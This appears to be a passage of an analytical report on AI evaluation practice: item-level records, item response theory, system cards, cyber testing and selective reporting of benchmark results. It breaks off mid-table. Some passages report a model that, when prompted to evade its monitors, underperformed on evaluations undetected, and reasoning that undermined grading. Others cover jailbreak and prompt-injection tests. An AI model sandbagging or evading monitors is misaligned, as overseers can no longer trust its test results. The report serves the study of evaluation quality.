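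The model would have looked very weak from its aggregate score of zero alone. The item-level records showed that its answers were blank, but Batzner and colleagues needed HELM's lower-level files to find out why. They acknowledge that their format can reveal a discrepancy but not always its cause.

On WikiFact, the factual-recall test with sampled answers, the scores agreed in 92.2% of cases for Pythia, 92.0% for Vicuna and 92.7% for Falcon. Some disagreement is inevitable here. If a model has probability p of getting an item right, two independent runs agree with this probability:

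agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The first term covers two right answers and the second covers two wrong ones. Two runs agree half the time on an item with p = 0.5, and about 92% of the time on one with p = 0.04. So 92% agreement is plausible for a model that fails most items, even if nothing is wrong with either run. The two sets of files aren't quite comparable, though, because the official files contain one answer per question and the local files contain five. A second local run would have given a cleaner estimate of how much disagreement to expect from chance.

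Smaller disagreements remained, mostly for Pythia, in which the model had given a different answer to the same question. Differences in numerical precision, the tokenizer or the text-generation software could be responsible, but the records don't contain enough information to tell which.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Records from many models can also be used to evaluate the questions themselves. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish such records by default, and introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions. OpenEval groups the responses by question and stores the original question separately from the prompt that each model received.

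The paper uses two statistics that designers of school and psychological tests have relied on for decades. The first is an item's difficulty index:

difficulty of item i = average score on item i across models / maximum score

Confusingly, a higher value means an easier item. The second is discrimination, which measures whether an item separates strong models from weak ones:

discrimination of item i = correlation between the score on item i and the total score on all other items

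Suppose four models score 90, 80, 60 and 50 on the rest of a test. If only the top two get an item right, its difficulty index is 0.5 and its discrimination is 0.95. If only the bottom two get it right, the difficulty index is the same but the discrimination is −0.95, which may mean that the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous.

The OpenEval team found that 373 of 1,000 items on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were easy for 72 models released since June 2024. Each of these items had a difficulty index of at least 0.8, and a higher index means an easier item.

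The team's most striking example is a task from bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning tests. A typical item says that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, along with similar facts about other animals, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The answer is "mouse". If the items measure deduction, success should depend on how well a model deduces, whatever the animal. The team used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that the same models tend to get right, and sorted the items into three clusters:

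| Cluster | Items with answer "mouse" | "Cat" | "Wolf" | "Sheep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 225 | 221 | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 326 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

The clusters match the answers almost perfectly, although "mouse" and "cat" share one. Some models seem to favor particular animals, perhaps because being afraid of a wolf makes more sense than being afraid of a sheep. A model that tends to answer "wolf" will get the wolf items right without any deduction. The paper calls this a potential misalignment between the test and its purpose, which seems right. A single accuracy figure would not have shown the pattern.

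### Item response theory

A difficulty index depends on which models took the test, since an item looks easier if more strong models try it. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the models' abilities and the items' properties together. A common version is:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, and b and a are the item's difficulty (higher now means harder) and discrimination. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and higher discrimination makes that chance rise more steeply with ability.

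Records of every question can also help shorten expensive tests. If the difficulty of each task is known, software can choose the next one based on how well the agent has done so far. *Model or Scaffold?* used 25 tasks chosen this way to predict agents' scores on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 7.0 points for the plain success rate on 25 random tasks. A full run can cost hundreds of dollars, so stored records could make some of the missing third-party tests of agents affordable.

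Records of every test question can also help find wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items and added them to Every Eval Ever. For each item, they compared two curves, one in which stronger models are more likely to give the official answer and one in which they are less likely. If the second fits better, the official answer is suspect. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys, not counting items with no single best answer.

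GPT-5.4 made that judgment after weighing the opinions of several strong models, so the check isn't independent of the disagreement that made the items suspect. A simpler method, which counts how many of the ten best models reject the official answer, reached 91.5%. Strong models sometimes all choose the same plausible wrong answer, and Land and Bikel recommend using their list to decide which items people should review.

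### Too few models, and too similar

School tests may have thousands of test-takers, but some datasets in OpenEval have responses from only 11 models. With 11 independent models, the standard error of a difficulty index near 0.5 is about 0.15, and a discrimination has to reach about 0.6 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level. Running the same models again doesn't solve this. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that repeated answers make each model's score more precise but don't add any test-takers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that if every model passes an item, or every model fails it, the estimate of its difficulty becomes infinite.

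Models may also share mistakes, because many learn from the same web pages and some are versions of each other. Land and Bikel excluded models with nearly identical patterns of right and wrong answers, but still consider the effective number of independent models to be below 114.

The OpenEval team tested how much its estimates depend on the choice of models by removing each developer's models in turn from a pool of 122. The estimates for MMLU-Pro items barely changed, with correlations above 0.98 even after removing all 27 Qwen models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) got average correlations of at least 0.97 when dropping one model at a time from a group of 12. These high correlations don't show that the estimates are accurate. Dropping one of the 12 models leaves the other 11 unchanged, and a mistake that all 12 learned from the same source would remain after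 every removal.

Even accurate values apply only to the models used to estimate them. Liu and colleagues found that the SWE-bench tasks on which the top ten submissions all did equally well had higher average discrimination than the tasks that still separated those submissions. The tasks with equal results distinguished 2023 agents from 2025 agents very well, but they couldn't help anyone choose among the best agents.

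### Leaks, extra work and dangerous answers

One objection to publishing item-level records is contamination. If test questions and their answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well from memory.

The OpenEval team replies that secrecy also makes contamination harder to prevent, because developers can't filter out test questions they don't know about. Publishing the questions helps only if developers want to filter them out, since a developer who wants a high score can train on them instead.

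The team also argues that item-level responses help outsiders look for contamination, and Land and Bikel provide an example. Their method flagged some of the benchmarks' official answers as wrong. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that rates other models' answers, agreed with 78% of those flagged answers, compared with 38% for similar models. A model that rates answers on their merits is unlikely to reproduce a benchmark's mistakes. But the developer hasn't released the training data, so Land and Bikel can't tell whether it trained the model on the answers or tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

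OpenEval's paper proposes three safeguards. Benchmark owners could keep some items secret and compare scores on the secret and public parts, if both are equally hard. They could restrict access to registered researchers who accept conditions on use. Or they could publish the items after a delay, such as one evaluation cycle. Each safeguard has a drawback. Outsiders can't look for wrong answer keys in secret items, one careless registered user can leak a whole dataset, and the evaluated models may no longer be in use after a delay. The team acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work or whether a community could sustain them.

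Paired comparisons and estimates of item difficulty and discrimination need only a stable identifier and a score for each item, not the text. The bAbI analysis also needed the answers, and confirming that an answer key is wrong requires the question. Every Eval Ever's item-level format currently requires the input, so a tester who wanted to publish only scores would need another format.

The second objection is that filing the records takes work. For a single test on a common harness, the answers already exist once the test has run, so the tester only has to convert, check and upload them. Maintaining a shared collection is a larger job, and the OpenEval team concedes that it needs lasting funding. Testers also don't always keep what their software produces. Liu and colleagues had to exclude ten of the 22 submissions to the multimodal version of SWE-bench because their files gave only the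 number of solved tasks, not which ones were solved.

Confidential material is harder to handle. A hospital's test may contain patient records, and a company may have licensed its questions from a publisher. The OpenEval team asks for release only where it is legal and ethical, and notes that registering users doesn't remove privacy or licensing restrictions.

The paper doesn't discuss hazardous outputs. If a model passes a test of helping someone make a pathogen or break into a network, its correct answers may be instructions for doing so. Restricted access might work for these answers too, but leaking them would do more damage than contaminating a benchmark. Publishing only the score for each question would be safer and still allow paired comparisons, though outsiders would have to trust the tester's grading.

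## What can a written report say that a record cannot?

A record contains no conclusions, even with every question and answer attached, whereas a system card contains many, along with explanations, warnings and corrections. Whether records can replace reports depends on how much of this material can fit into a record's fields.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good test case because it mixes all of these. OpenAI released it alongside the model on September 3 and revised it on three later dates that month.

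### Sorting a system card

Four of the nine sentences on static jailbreak tests fit the Every Eval Ever schema as it stands. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to help with something it should refuse.) The four sentences describe the prompt set, define the metric as the share of attacks the model refused, explain that brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and note that two older models scored lower.

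Two more details would fit in a record if the schema had a field for how the tester chose the items. The first is that attacker models wrote the prompts, with instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The second is that half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

The other three sentences are mainly argument. OpenAI writes that the older models' lower scores are expected, because the prompts targeted them, and that these scores don't represent performance on real traffic. It also believes that Astra's high refusal rates reflect its robustness training.

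Without the warning about older models, accurate records could make two equally robust models look very different. Suppose each model is fooled by 10% of prompts, independently of the other. If a tester keeps only the prompts that fooled the old model, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores 90%. Both scores are correct, and every other field in the two records could be too.

In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts in a similar way, part of the gap comes from that selection. A field naming the models that the prompts targeted would alert readers to this, but they would still have to work out how the targeting affects the comparison.

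Statements elsewhere in the card can be sorted in the same way:

| OpenAI's statement | Where it could go |
|---|---|
| Resistance to indirect prompt injection (hijacking a model with instructions hidden in a web page or file) rose from 96.23% to 99.79% | Existing score fields |
| The jailbreak tests left out the safeguards that protect the public version | New field for active safeguards |
| Astra's first HealthBench scores came from a misconfigured test | New field for known faults |
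| Scores in earlier system cards are generally not comparable with these | New fields for the versions of the grader, policy and dataset |
| Recent models do so well on two older prompt-injection tests that OpenAI dropped them | New field for the benchmark's status |
| Finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings | Prose |
| Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability | Prose |

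Some statements in the middle group would be better recorded as data. OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores 19 days after publication, but its change log entry includes neither the old scores nor a description of the mistake. Under Every Eval Ever's proposed rules, the old record would have stayed in the collection with a link to the new one.

A record can hold even a result that is a curve rather than a single score. In one jailbreak test, an attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them, so there is a different score for each n. Evaluation Cards already stores k next to the score for a similar metric, pass@k, and it could do the same with n.

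Transcripts are harder to capture in a record. OpenAI checked how often Astra's written reasoning mentioned how someone would grade or monitor it, and how often the model then acted on this in a way that undermined the test. Six days after publication, OpenAI removed a comparison chart from this part of the card to reduce confusion, and added excerpts from the model's reasoning to illustrate the difference. An item-level file could hold the excerpts and a yes or no for each. But someone has to write down why they interpreted one excerpt as undermining the test and another as harmless before anyone can dispute that interpretation.

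A record also covers only one result, and one result can change how people should read another. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Anyone who sees a low score on a test of a dangerous ability would want to know this. OpenAI adds that such findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, which makes them less alarming. Someone who read only the record of the dangerous-ability test would have no reason to look for the finding or OpenAI's explanation of it.

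Judgements about thresholds also depend on argument. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach "Critical" either by developing working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. During testing, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for Astra. A field could store "not reached", "cannot rule out" or "reached", but somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a system "hardened".

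A label without an explanation can mislead readers about why it changed. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in earlier cybersecurity evaluations. Someone who saw only the two labels might assume that the new models had done worse on a test.

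### Twelve successes in twelve runs

A shorter document shows how much the context of a score can matter. The UK's AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives most of the details that a record would need:

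| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-release version |
| Evaluator | AI Security Institute, third party |
| Date of test | November 10–13, 2026 |
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $168 |

All of this is correct, but a reader could easily conclude from it that anyone with access to the model can break into a well-protected company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that count against this conclusion: the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access.

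The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains in its abstract that, because the safeguards were off, the test measured what the model can do rather than what a member of the public can get it to do. A government needs this kind of test if it wants to know what happens when someone gets around the safeguards.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite problem in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities. If a developer reports only tests with safeguards on, a model can look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak. So "safeguards: off" is a limitation or a strength depending on the reader, and the field alone doesn't show which.

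Because the test had no defenders, it shows whether the model could get in, but not whether a security team would have noticed and stopped it.

A record could list "extra starting access" in a field for known faults, but that entry wouldn't show whether the models would have succeeded without the access. Someone would have to check the logs to see whether they used it, or correct the error and run the test again. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so if it had the same access, the access alone was not enough to succeed.

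The number of runs needs explaining too. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The success rate is 100% without that run and 92% if it counts as a failure. Leaving it out is reasonable if the model had nothing to do with the problem, but a field containing "11 of 11" would not show that someone had decided to exclude a run.

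Software could also fill in the uncertainty field misleadingly. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the usual formula gives:

standard error = √(1 × (1 − 1) / 12) = 0

The formula is a poor approximation when a model passes or fails every run, so a zero here does not mean the result is certain. A model that fails 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

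Constantin reports that the institute thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The network's design followed many good security practices and was reviewed by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so there is a case for calling the network a hardened target. The missing defenders and the setup error weaken that case. A record could store all of these facts as fields, but deciding how much each one counts requires an argument.

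### Documents with fixed questions

Several research groups have proposed formats that are more structured than a report but leave more room for explanation than a record. BenchmarkCards describes a benchmark independently of any model. Reuel and colleagues show the card for GPQA, a set of 448 very difficult science questions. The card gives the benchmark's subjects, language, task type and scoring method.

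*Eval Factsheets* (2025) documents how an evaluation works, using a questionnaire on five dimensions: context, scope, structure, method and alignment. The paper applies it to three very different tests. ImageNet checks how well models classify pictures, HumanEval runs the code that a model writes, and MT-Bench uses one model to judge another's answers.

Both of these formats describe a test rather than a particular run of it, so they suit information that stays the same from run to run, such as how OpenAI's attacker models produced the jailbreak prompts. They have no obvious place for information about a single run, such as the setup error in the Zero Energy test.

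STREAM comes closest to an ordinary report. It is a checklist of 28 questions in six groups, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Some of the questions could be fields in a record, such as the number of items, the exact version of the model and the safety measures active during the test. Others need a paragraph:

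- What results would show that the model has a dangerous ability, or that it doesn't?
- What evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong?
- How long did the developer have to interpret the results before release?
- Did anyone involved disagree about what the results meant?

STREAM's questions give the argument a structure without turning it into data. A reader can check whether a developer has answered each question and then judge the answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses STREAM this way to compare three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard existed.

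The checklist would also reveal some changes to a benchmark that aren't clear from its name. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, with open-ended questions instead of the original multiple-choice ones. A record labeled "ProtocolQA" would list that score alongside scores from the easier multiple-choice version.

When details are too dangerous to publish, one proposal is for developers to show them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. A record could link to such a statement, but the statement's value would depend on how far readers trust the body.

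The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, so a report on a badly designed test can still get full marks. None of the 28 questions is directly about faults during a run, so a developer could answer them all without mentioning a setup error.

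### How much documentation reaches the database

Evaluation Cards combines results from Every Eval Ever with benchmark descriptions from an automated version of BenchmarkCards. A language model writes these descriptions from catalogs, data repositories and papers. Reuel and colleagues measured how many of 28 fields had content for each of 635 benchmarks. The median was three fields (10.7%).

They conclude that benchmarks are thinly documented, but the median of 10.7% depends heavily on the automated cards, which 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card had 93% of the fields filled and the rest had 11%. If the pattern holds across the collection, the typical benchmark scores low because nobody has generated a card for it, and its developers may have documented it well in a paper. Weighting the two groups by size would give an average of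 about 38%.

Fill rates for individual fields ranged from 100% for the score to 0.0% for two others. One of the empty fields is for a link to a preregistration, a public plan that fixes how a study will work before anyone knows the results. No links reached the database, but some AI evaluations may still have been preregistered. The other is for whether a benchmark is still in use, where the status of OpenAI's two abandoned prompt-injection tests would go. Developers have to fill in that field themselves because the software doesn't extract it.

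The collection has few details about how testers made their decisions, partly by design. Reuel and colleagues left out commitments made before a run, pilot runs and changes during a run because these rarely appear in published results. They argue that asking for them would add the kind of work that has kept people from adopting earlier formats. They leave this information to preregistrations and audit documents, and plan to link to systems for both once they are in place.

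Evaluation Cards, the most ambitious attempt so far to make evaluation records readable, also deliberately does not judge whether a score is good enough for a particular use or legal requirement, since the answer depends on the country and the purpose. So it is not meant to replace the part of a system card where a developer argues that a model is safe to release.

### Two views of the same record

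To find out what readers need, Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who run AI evaluations or use the results. The paper reports ten interviewees in some places and twelve in others, but twelve is probably right because the list of participants has twelve entries. The interviewees include government testers, company engineers and the head of policy at a non-profit.

Nearly all the technical evaluators and most of the policy participants asked whether someone else could rerun a test. Everyone in the policy group wanted to know who had reported a result. They also wanted clear takeaways, because policymakers have little time to piece together technical details.

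Evaluation Cards has two views. The research view lists missing settings and gives warnings such as "Scores diverge by 0.07 across different setups: Temperature, Shot Count". The summary view, which is the default, turns the same data into plain sentences. If the prompt settings are missing, it displays "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also has short notes on what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

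One participant preferred Evaluation Cards to every other way of reviewing results, and another thought they saved a huge amount of time. This is weak evidence, since the team recruited participants through its own contacts and more than half were in North America. It also doesn't show that readers of the summary view draw the right conclusions. Usability had yet to be tested systematically.

The summary view is nevertheless the best argument that software could take over some of the writing. A company has little reason to mention in a launch post that its own results are missing settings, but software can add that sentence to every result that lacks them, in the same words for every developer. Software also makes corrections easier. If OpenAI had generated its text from records, it could have corrected the HealthBench scores once, and every sentence based on them would have changed.

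But such sentences can only restate what the fields contain. For Zero Energy, software could write that the safeguards were off and that the setup contained an error. To add that the success still supports a "Critical" rating, it would need either a record of somebody's judgement or a language model to make one. If the judgement came from a language model, readers would get an argument that no evaluator had made.

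### Framing and false completeness

Critics of written reports can point out that developers choose how to present their own results. For example, OpenAI describes Astra's gain on indirect prompt injection, from 96.23% to 99.79%, as substantial. That is an increase of 3.6 percentage points. It is also an 18-fold drop in the failure rate, from 3.77% to 0.21%. And if attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would still get through about 19% of the time:

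1 − 0.9979^100 ≈ 0.19

All three descriptions are accurate, but they leave different impressions. A record with the two scores and the metric's definition lets readers choose for themselves.

OpenAI's discussion of image tests is unbalanced in a subtler way. OpenAI reports that Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and that a decline on hateful content was not statistically significant, but it doesn't report whether the improvements were significant. If every score had a standard error, readers could apply the same test to both.

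A written report can also expose its developer to criticism. One of the seven points in the card's overview is that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. OpenAI then reassures readers that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Readers may find this unconvincing, but they can see OpenAI's argument and object to it.

The fields in a record can mislead readers because they look neutral. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", where a developer presents a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation, and they avoid letter grades and pass marks for this reason. But Evaluation Cards calculates a completeness score between 0 and 1 for each benchmark, which a developer could easily quote in a launch post.

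That score can miss serious problems. The software that checks the automated cards looks for factual errors, not omissions, so an accurate but trivial sentence can fill a field while a known flaw goes unmentioned. Evaluation Cards covers contamination only in free-text notes on limitations, which don't count towards completeness. A benchmark could therefore get a perfect score even if nobody had checked whether the answers were in models' training data.

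McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests among other corporate scandals. A database of those tests could also have had every field filled in.

The most useful arrangement is probably a written report in which every number links to its record. If someone copied the Zero Energy result to a leaderboard, fields in the record could still note the missing safeguards, the lack of defenders and the setup error. The argument for a "Critical" rating would stay in the report, under a named author whom other experts could challenge.

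## Can a database of results show what was left out?

Suppose a public database has algebra and coding results for Alder but none for law or medicine. Alder's developer, Arbor, may never have run the two missing tests, may have run them and kept the scores to itself, or may have published the scores in a document but nobody has added them to the database. A reader who has only the database can't tell which.

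Missing results are also too common to be suspicious in themselves. The Evaluation Cards site that Reuel and colleagues audited had results for only 1.4% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Even GPT-5, with results from 19 organizations, had none for more than 500 of the 635 benchmarks. The site's software can flag an empty field in a record but not a missing record. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations, which leaves gaps that are "extremely difficult to define".

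A reader can't recognize an omission without a separate list of what should be there, such as a set of benchmarks required for every model, a host's log of every submission, or a plan the tester published beforehand. The Open LLM Leaderboard ran every model on the same six benchmarks, so a missing score would have stood out. Every Eval Ever has no required set because volunteers file whatever results they have.

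Batzner and colleagues' proposed rule against deleting records helps a little. If Arbor has filed a poor score in medicine, it can't quietly withdraw the record. But the rule applies only to records that reach the database, so it may also give Arbor a reason not to file.

### Five ways to select a result

Developers can be selective about the benchmark, the version of the model, the settings or number of attempts, the metric or part of the benchmark, and the rivals in a comparison. Records help with some of these much more than with others:

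| What Arbor selects | What records can reveal | What they can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Tests with results for rivals but not for Alder | Whether Arbor ran those tests |
| Model version | Different versions behind different scores | Versions that Arbor tested and dropped |
| Settings or attempt | Settings that change from one benchmark to the next | Attempts that Arbor never filed |
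| Metric or subset | Missing items and other metrics, if Arbor files every answer | Either of these, if Arbor files only a total |
| Rival | Stronger rivals, and better scores for the same rival | Rivals that nobody has tested |

A database is most useful for exposing an unfair choice of rival. If Arbor compares Alder only with Birch, anyone can look up other models on the same benchmark and check whether Arbor used an unusually low score for Birch. Evaluation Cards lists scores from three organizations for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranging from 84.7% (LLM Stats) to 98.9% (Artificial Analysis). A competitor could cite the lowest score and name a genuine source. Ritzert's comparison of baselines across papers worked because other people had published the better scores.

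Item-level records let readers detect a selective metric or subset. Readers can recalculate the score with a different metric, and they can compare the rows with the benchmark's full list of items. If SafeReply has 1,000 messages and Arbor's file has 940, 60 are missing.

Repeated attempts are much harder to detect. Suppose Alder's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. If Arbor runs the test ten times and files only the best run, the score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, even though every field in the record is correct.

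Exact model names can show that a developer used different versions of a model for different tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If Meta had filed a record for each result and named the model accurately, readers could have seen that the models differed.

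Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized for human preference. Someone who shortened the name to "Llama 4 Maverick" when copying the score would have removed the only sign that it was a different model.

### Which benchmarks developers report

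Two recent releases, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, came without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). One possible reason is that several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU, so the test no longer separates them. The paper therefore doesn't treat a missing score as evidence of poor performance. It says developers may also drop a benchmark because of its cost or to make a model look better. The omission also affects developers of Indian models, which get their strongest results on these two benchmarks.

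One way to find unusual gaps is to start from the benchmarks that developers commonly report. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) collected the benchmarks in the main capability tables of five release reports from March and April 2026, covering Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. They merged different names for the same benchmark, kept those that appeared in at least two reports, and removed any that didn't suit their audit.

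They wanted a list of influential benchmarks to check for errors, but a similar list could also show which results developers should be expected to report. If four developers report a benchmark and a fifth doesn't, readers can reasonably ask the fifth why.

The drawback is that such a list reflects the developers' own choices. A test on which every model does badly may never appear in two reports, and neither may a benchmark that a developer builds for itself. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues give the example of BioMysteryBench, which Anthropic developed and then highlighted in the release of Claude Fable 5.

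Developers can also have good reasons for dropping a popular benchmark. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and published an explanation that included two tasks with unreliable grading. An AI agent that Wang and colleagues built to audit benchmarks flagged both tasks without seeing OpenAI's post. Across 168 benchmarks, the agent reported major flaws in 25.7% of the tasks it checked. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of 56 sampled findings. With so many flawed tasks, a developer could give a legitimate reason for dropping many benchmarks, including one on which its new model did badly.

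There is little systematic evidence that developers choose benchmarks that favor their models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulty on a common scale. It compared nine benchmarks on which leading labs had reported results with ten on which they hadn't. If labs had tuned their models for the first group, or reported only their good scores, models should have appeared more capable on it. The study found no statistically significant evidence of either practice.

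That test is fairly weak, though. Nineteen benchmarks are not many, and one report from a lab was enough to put a benchmark in the first group. The comparison would probably miss a lab that usually reports a benchmark but omits it for one disappointing model.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also cite a Gemini model that scored 65.22% on MMLU in an outside test and 71.8% in Google's paper, both five-shot. But the two scores may not be comparable, and the gap doesn't show that Google withheld a result.

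### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of private testing comes from Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources covering 2 million battles (contests between two models) and 243 models. They also scraped about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 to find out which companies were testing unreleased models under anonymous labels.

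"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Including the separate leaderboard for image tasks, Meta's total was 43. The paper identified ten private variants from Google over the three months it studied, and none from academic labs. A company could compare the scores of all its variants, release the best one, and leave the others unpublished.

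Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much private testing raised Llama 4's rating or how Meta chose which variant to list. They used a simulation and a live experiment to estimate the effect such testing could have.

The simulation generated families of variants with an average rating of 1200 and recorded the highest rating in each. The paper reports in one place that testing 10 variants raises the highest rating by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. These results are inconsistent, because under the same assumptions testing 20 variants must raise the highest rating more than testing 10.

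The researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result permanently, including those of private variants, and to ban developers from retracting scores. They also recommended a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time.

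Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and explains that the project began after they noticed Arena was showing one of their models to voters less often than proprietary ones. Their co-authors came from universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

### Arena's reply and its current policy

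Arena rejected the charge of favoritism in its response. It wrote that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, including models for image tasks.

Arena also objected to both estimates. It argued that the confidence intervals for the two identical models overlapped, so the gap between their ratings was consistent with ordinary noise. This is correct, since the ratings were only 17 points apart and each interval extended about 20 points either way. But it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one.

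The objection to the simulation is stronger. The gain depends on how much the variants' ratings vary, and Arena pointed out that Singh and colleagues had chosen that spread arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. For evenly matched models, a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good variants will on average be rated 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 variants would gain about 22 points.

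This calculation assumes that the variants are equally good, so the winner is merely lucky and its advantage will fade as new votes arrive. If the variants differ in quality, some of the advantage will last. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

However, the variant that wins the most votes on Arena may not be the best at other tasks. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related set of questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it made only limited gains on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself.

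Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still permits developers to test several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels. Arena gives the results to the developer privately and then removes the model. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a variant gets a public score if the company decides to release it and it meets Arena's requirements.

The rules for released models are stricter. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score. If the developer tested the model anonymously before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. LMArena's earlier *Leaderboard Policy* used a similar label only when more than ten models had been in private testing at once. Developers that get a score before a public release must also confirm in writing that they will release the same model, which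 addresses the problem with Llama 4 Maverick.

New votes reduce the effect of luck, but readers still can't find out how many variants a developer rejected or how those variants scored. Arena has this information in its log, but a database that copies its public leaderboard gets only the variants that developers chose to release. Arena may have a commercial reason to keep the other results private, because it sells evaluations to AI developers.

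### The best of 27 variants

On a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, the effect of luck is easier to calculate. Suppose that Arbor trains 27 variants of Alder, and that each would get 70% of questions right on an endless version of the test. On 500 items, the standard error of each score is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points

If the 27 scores were independent, the highest would on average be 2.0 standard errors above 70%. Arbor could therefore expect to publish a score of about 74% for a model no better than the other 26.

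In practice, the scores won't be independent, because an easy set of questions raises them all, as it did for Alder and Birch. Arbor can benefit only from the part of the luck that differs between variants. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, then:

expected gain = standard error × m × √(1 − ρ)

Here m is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the mean and the highest of k independent draws from a normal distribution. These are the gains on the 500-item test, in percentage points:

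| Variants tested | m | Gain if scores are independent | Gain if correlation is 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
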